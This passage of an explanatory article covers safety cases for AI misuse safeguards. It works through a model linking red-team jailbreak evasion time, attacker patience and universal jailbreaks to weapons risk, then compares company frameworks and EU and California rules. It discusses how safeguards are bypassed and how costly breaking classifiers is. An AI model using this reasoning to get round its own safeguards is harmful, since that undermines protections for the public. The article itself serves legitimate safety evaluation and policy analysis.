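Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a successful one, and f(t) is the distribution of t, the time attackers are willing to invest. The probability that an attempt succeeds after time t is p_none(t) without an assistant and p_post(t) with the safeguarded one. Each integral averages one of these probabilities over all attackers.

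As printed, the equation for R_none contains p_pre, the success curve for an assistant *without* safeguards. This must be a slip, since the definitions require p_none. Safeguards can only slow attackers down in this model, so R_post would never exceed R_none as printed, and the uplift would always be zero or negative, however dangerous the assistant was.

One more equation connects p_post to the red team's results:

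p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with an unprotected assistant makes Q requests a day, so r requests take r/Q days. Evading safeguards adds E(r) days. After that delay, the attacker has the same chance of success as someone who got the same r answers without any obstacles. The model therefore assumes that safeguards only delay attackers, who still make the same requests in the same order.

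### An illustrative project

Suppose a project needs 60 answers and an attacker can use three a day, so the project takes 20 days without safeguards. With safeguards, each answer takes an extra day of evasion, which brings the total to 80 days. Suppose also that attackers' patience follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 days, so the share still working after t days is e^(−t/30). The safeguards then reduce the share who finish from 51% to 7%. If a universal jailbreak cuts the total delay from 60 days to two, the project takes 22 days and the share who finish rises to 48%.

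To turn these shares into a risk estimate, suppose also that ten people start such a project each year, that 2% of those who finish cause the harm, and that the project would take 150 days without AI.

| Situation (illustrative) | Days needed | Attackers who finish | Average time between successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 150 | 0.7% | 742 years |
| Assistant without safeguards | 20 | 51% | 9.7 years |
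| Assistant with safeguards | 80 | 7% | 72 years |
| Assistant with safeguards, after a universal jailbreak | 22 | 48% | 10.4 years |

The safeguarded assistant adds about 0.0125 expected successes a year, or one every 80 years. If the company's threshold is one extra success every 50 years, it can release the assistant. After the jailbreak, the uplift is more than seven times as high, which is far above the threshold.

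These safeguards fall far short of the direct target of one failure in 100 million attempts. If the whole delay came from failed attempts, and an attacker made one every five minutes for eight hours a day, one success a day would mean a failure rate of about 1 in 100, a million times higher than the target. Yet the safeguards prevent 86% of the harm that the unprotected assistant would allow, because each attacker needs 60 successes and most give up before then.

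### The claims and the one-month response

The example safety case concludes that the assistant doesn't raise a certain class of risk above the threshold. It breaks this conclusion into smaller claims.

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant can add serious risk only by helping novices along one known route | Expert judgement of capability tests |
| The evaluation doesn't overstate the safeguards | Representative requests, realistic safeguards, and skilled and well-paid testers |
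| The uplift model doesn't understate the risk, now or a month ahead | Expert judgement of its inputs and assumptions |
| The company will correct a growing risk within a month | The company's written procedures |
| The safeguards will stay in place | The same procedures, and the lack of any outsider likely to remove them |

The company keeps testing after release, because many more people can then look for bypasses. If the risk is forecast to exceed the threshold, the company has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month figure arbitrary, and a company would replace it with a cautious estimate of its own response time.

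A simulation tests whether responding to a jailbreak within one month is fast enough. In it, attackers start projects at random times, and on a chosen day a universal jailbreak makes the safeguards useless. Attackers who are partway through a project keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant. With the example's inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, so a company that responds within one month has time to spare.

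In the illustrative 20-day project, however, someone who starts on the day the jailbreak appears can finish in 22 days, and people already partway through finish sooner. If they keep their progress, one month of exposure adds about as much risk as nine ordinary months. The uplift for that year rises to about 0.023 expected successes, above the 0.02 threshold, even though the company met its deadline. A company therefore has to rerun the simulation for each kind of harm.

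The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people start projects. That seems optimistic, because news that a model will now help with weapons could attract people who would never have tried otherwise.

### Where the argument is weakest

The calculation depends on the red team resembling or outperforming real attackers. One claim in the safety case is that individual testers are more competent than novices on average, but an average can hide the fastest attackers, who matter most. Suppose half of the attackers in the illustration need ten days to get past the safeguards and the other half need 110. The average delay is still 60 days, but the share who finish is 19% instead of 7%, and nearly all of them come from the faster half. A company should therefore use the full spread of its testers' results in the model and consider the risk from attackers who are faster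 than any of its testers.

Automation may help to close that gap. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describe a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons classifiers at least as well as all its bounty participants combined. In October 2026, Anthropic declared that, by its own assessment, it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run on its biological classifiers since April. When it set the goal, the company warned that it might one day face attackers more sophisticated than its existing methods could simulate.

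The other inputs are harder to measure than the testers' time. Nobody has good data on how long would-be terrorists persist. If their average patience is 60 days instead of 30, 26% finish the 80-day project, compared with 0.5% if it is 15 days. The shape of the distribution also matters, because if 5% of attackers never give up, no delay can push the share who finish below 5%. Errors in the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply, so if each estimate is three times too low, the calculated risk is nine times too low.

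Estimates of what people could do without the assistant are also uncertain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could achieve with ordinary tools such as web search. Trials that compare people with and without a model do measure this, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) warns that the results depend on who takes part, how long the trial lasts and which tasks it includes.

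Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest choosing cautious values, but admit that too much caution would burden companies with false alarms. The model is probably more useful for finding which input matters most than for producing a figure reliable to within a factor of two.

Fast harms are a deeper problem, because the argument depends on safeguards slowing attackers down. Suppose a harm requires a single answer and one day of work, and safeguards add another day. If attackers' mean patience is 30 days, the share who finish falls only from 97% to 94%. A response that takes a month would also come far too late. Clymer and colleagues accept that their argument is hard to make for harms that need few requests, and they leave fast harms to future work. For such harms, a company again needs an extremely low failure rate, unless it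 withholds the capability from people it hasn't vetted.

The argument also leaves out attackers above novice level. A team can divide up the search for bypasses. If ten people shared the 60 days of evasion in the illustration, the project would take 26 days and the share who finish would rise to 42%. A state or a criminal group could also hire specialists. Even the novice's maximum budget of $30,000 is more than twice FAR.AI's lower bound on the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol with its method.

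Cybersecurity combines both problems. In September 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Some harms from such a model would require few requests, and skilled hackers would benefit from it too. A company could hardly claim that the model adds serious risk only by helping novices over several weeks.

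### What the companies require of themselves

The leading companies have each published a framework for managing the most serious risks from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July, says what every leading developer should do if its model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The developer should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This will probably require a strong case that jailbreaks can't reliably and sustainably get around the safeguards.

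Safeguards must be more reliable for more capable models. If a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, even well-resourced groups should be unlikely to jailbreak it reliably. Anthropic has in mind teams with millions of dollars and recently qualified scientists, who are far more capable than the novices in the example safety case.

Anthropic expects to meet the standard for known weapons but gives no guarantee, because of "continually adaptive attackers". It does promise to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers. Outsiders could test this, but it is a modest minimum because red-teamers later found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in that design.

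Anthropic's original policy was firmer. It committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It can still choose to pause. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on November 30 that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

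OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before the company releases a model with high capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. OpenAI can argue that users can't get dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. A group of the company's leaders reviews the evidence and advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides.

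OpenAI also lists ways to measure the safeguards, including red-teamers' success with a given amount of resources, the time needed to patch a known jailbreak, and testers' success at opening accounts without detection. These are close to the inputs the example safety case needs. The company says it will set a threshold for how effective each safeguard must be, but the framework doesn't include any. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice".

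The gap is wider for the most dangerous models. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of a model with *critical* capability until it has specified safeguards for that level. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, in cybersecurity, and the company announced stronger safeguards for its release. A few weeks earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework as Astra approached the threshold. The new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

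Google DeepMind comes closest to requiring a safety case by name. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, a model that reaches a dangerous capability level needs a safety case for its safeguards. The company makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. The framework sets no maximum failure rate for an adequate case.

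Anthropic and OpenAI also take other companies' models into account. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first judge that relaxing them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, say so publicly, and stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic requires approval from its board and an independent trust if its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other companies' models.

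### What the law requires

Neither California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act nor the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a maximum failure rate for safeguards. The California law requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and follow it. The EU code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, is more specific about safeguards. Signatories must set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, allow a safety margin, and use safeguards that can withstand jailbreaking.

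OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, shows how one company applies both. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. These figures define which harms count but don't limit how likely those harms may be. OpenAI will release a model only if the remaining risk is "acceptable" after allowing for safety margins. The company must also write down why the risk is acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail, which amounts to a short safety case.

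| Document | Standard for misuse safeguards | Who decides whether the company meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | A strong argument that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | Its chief executive and a senior safety officer |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm | Its chief executive or a delegate |
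| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | An adequate safety case | An internal governance body |
| EU code of practice | Acceptable risk under criteria that the company sets and justifies | The company, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office |
| California's act | A published framework that the company follows | The company, with penalties if it breaks the act |

### Whether a number would help

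None of these documents states how often a safeguard may fail, so a company can call almost any test result sufficient, and an outsider can't show that the company is wrong. A published limit would solve this problem only if someone could check that the safeguard met it. Neither the company nor a regulator could confirm a promise of one failure in 100 million attempts, for example.

OpenAI acknowledged a similar difficulty in September 2026, when it proposed safety cases for training models, as opposed to releasing them. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company calls such safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can easily become as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

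Limits on effort would be easier to check. A company could commit to withdrawing a model if skilled testers needed less than, say, 40 hours to find a universal jailbreak, or if the company took more than a week to fix one. It could also publish its threshold for yearly harm and the estimates that link the testers' hours to that threshold. Outsiders could then repeat the tests and dispute the estimates one at a time. They might still disagree widely about attackers' patience or the likely damage, but they would know which estimate they disagreed on.
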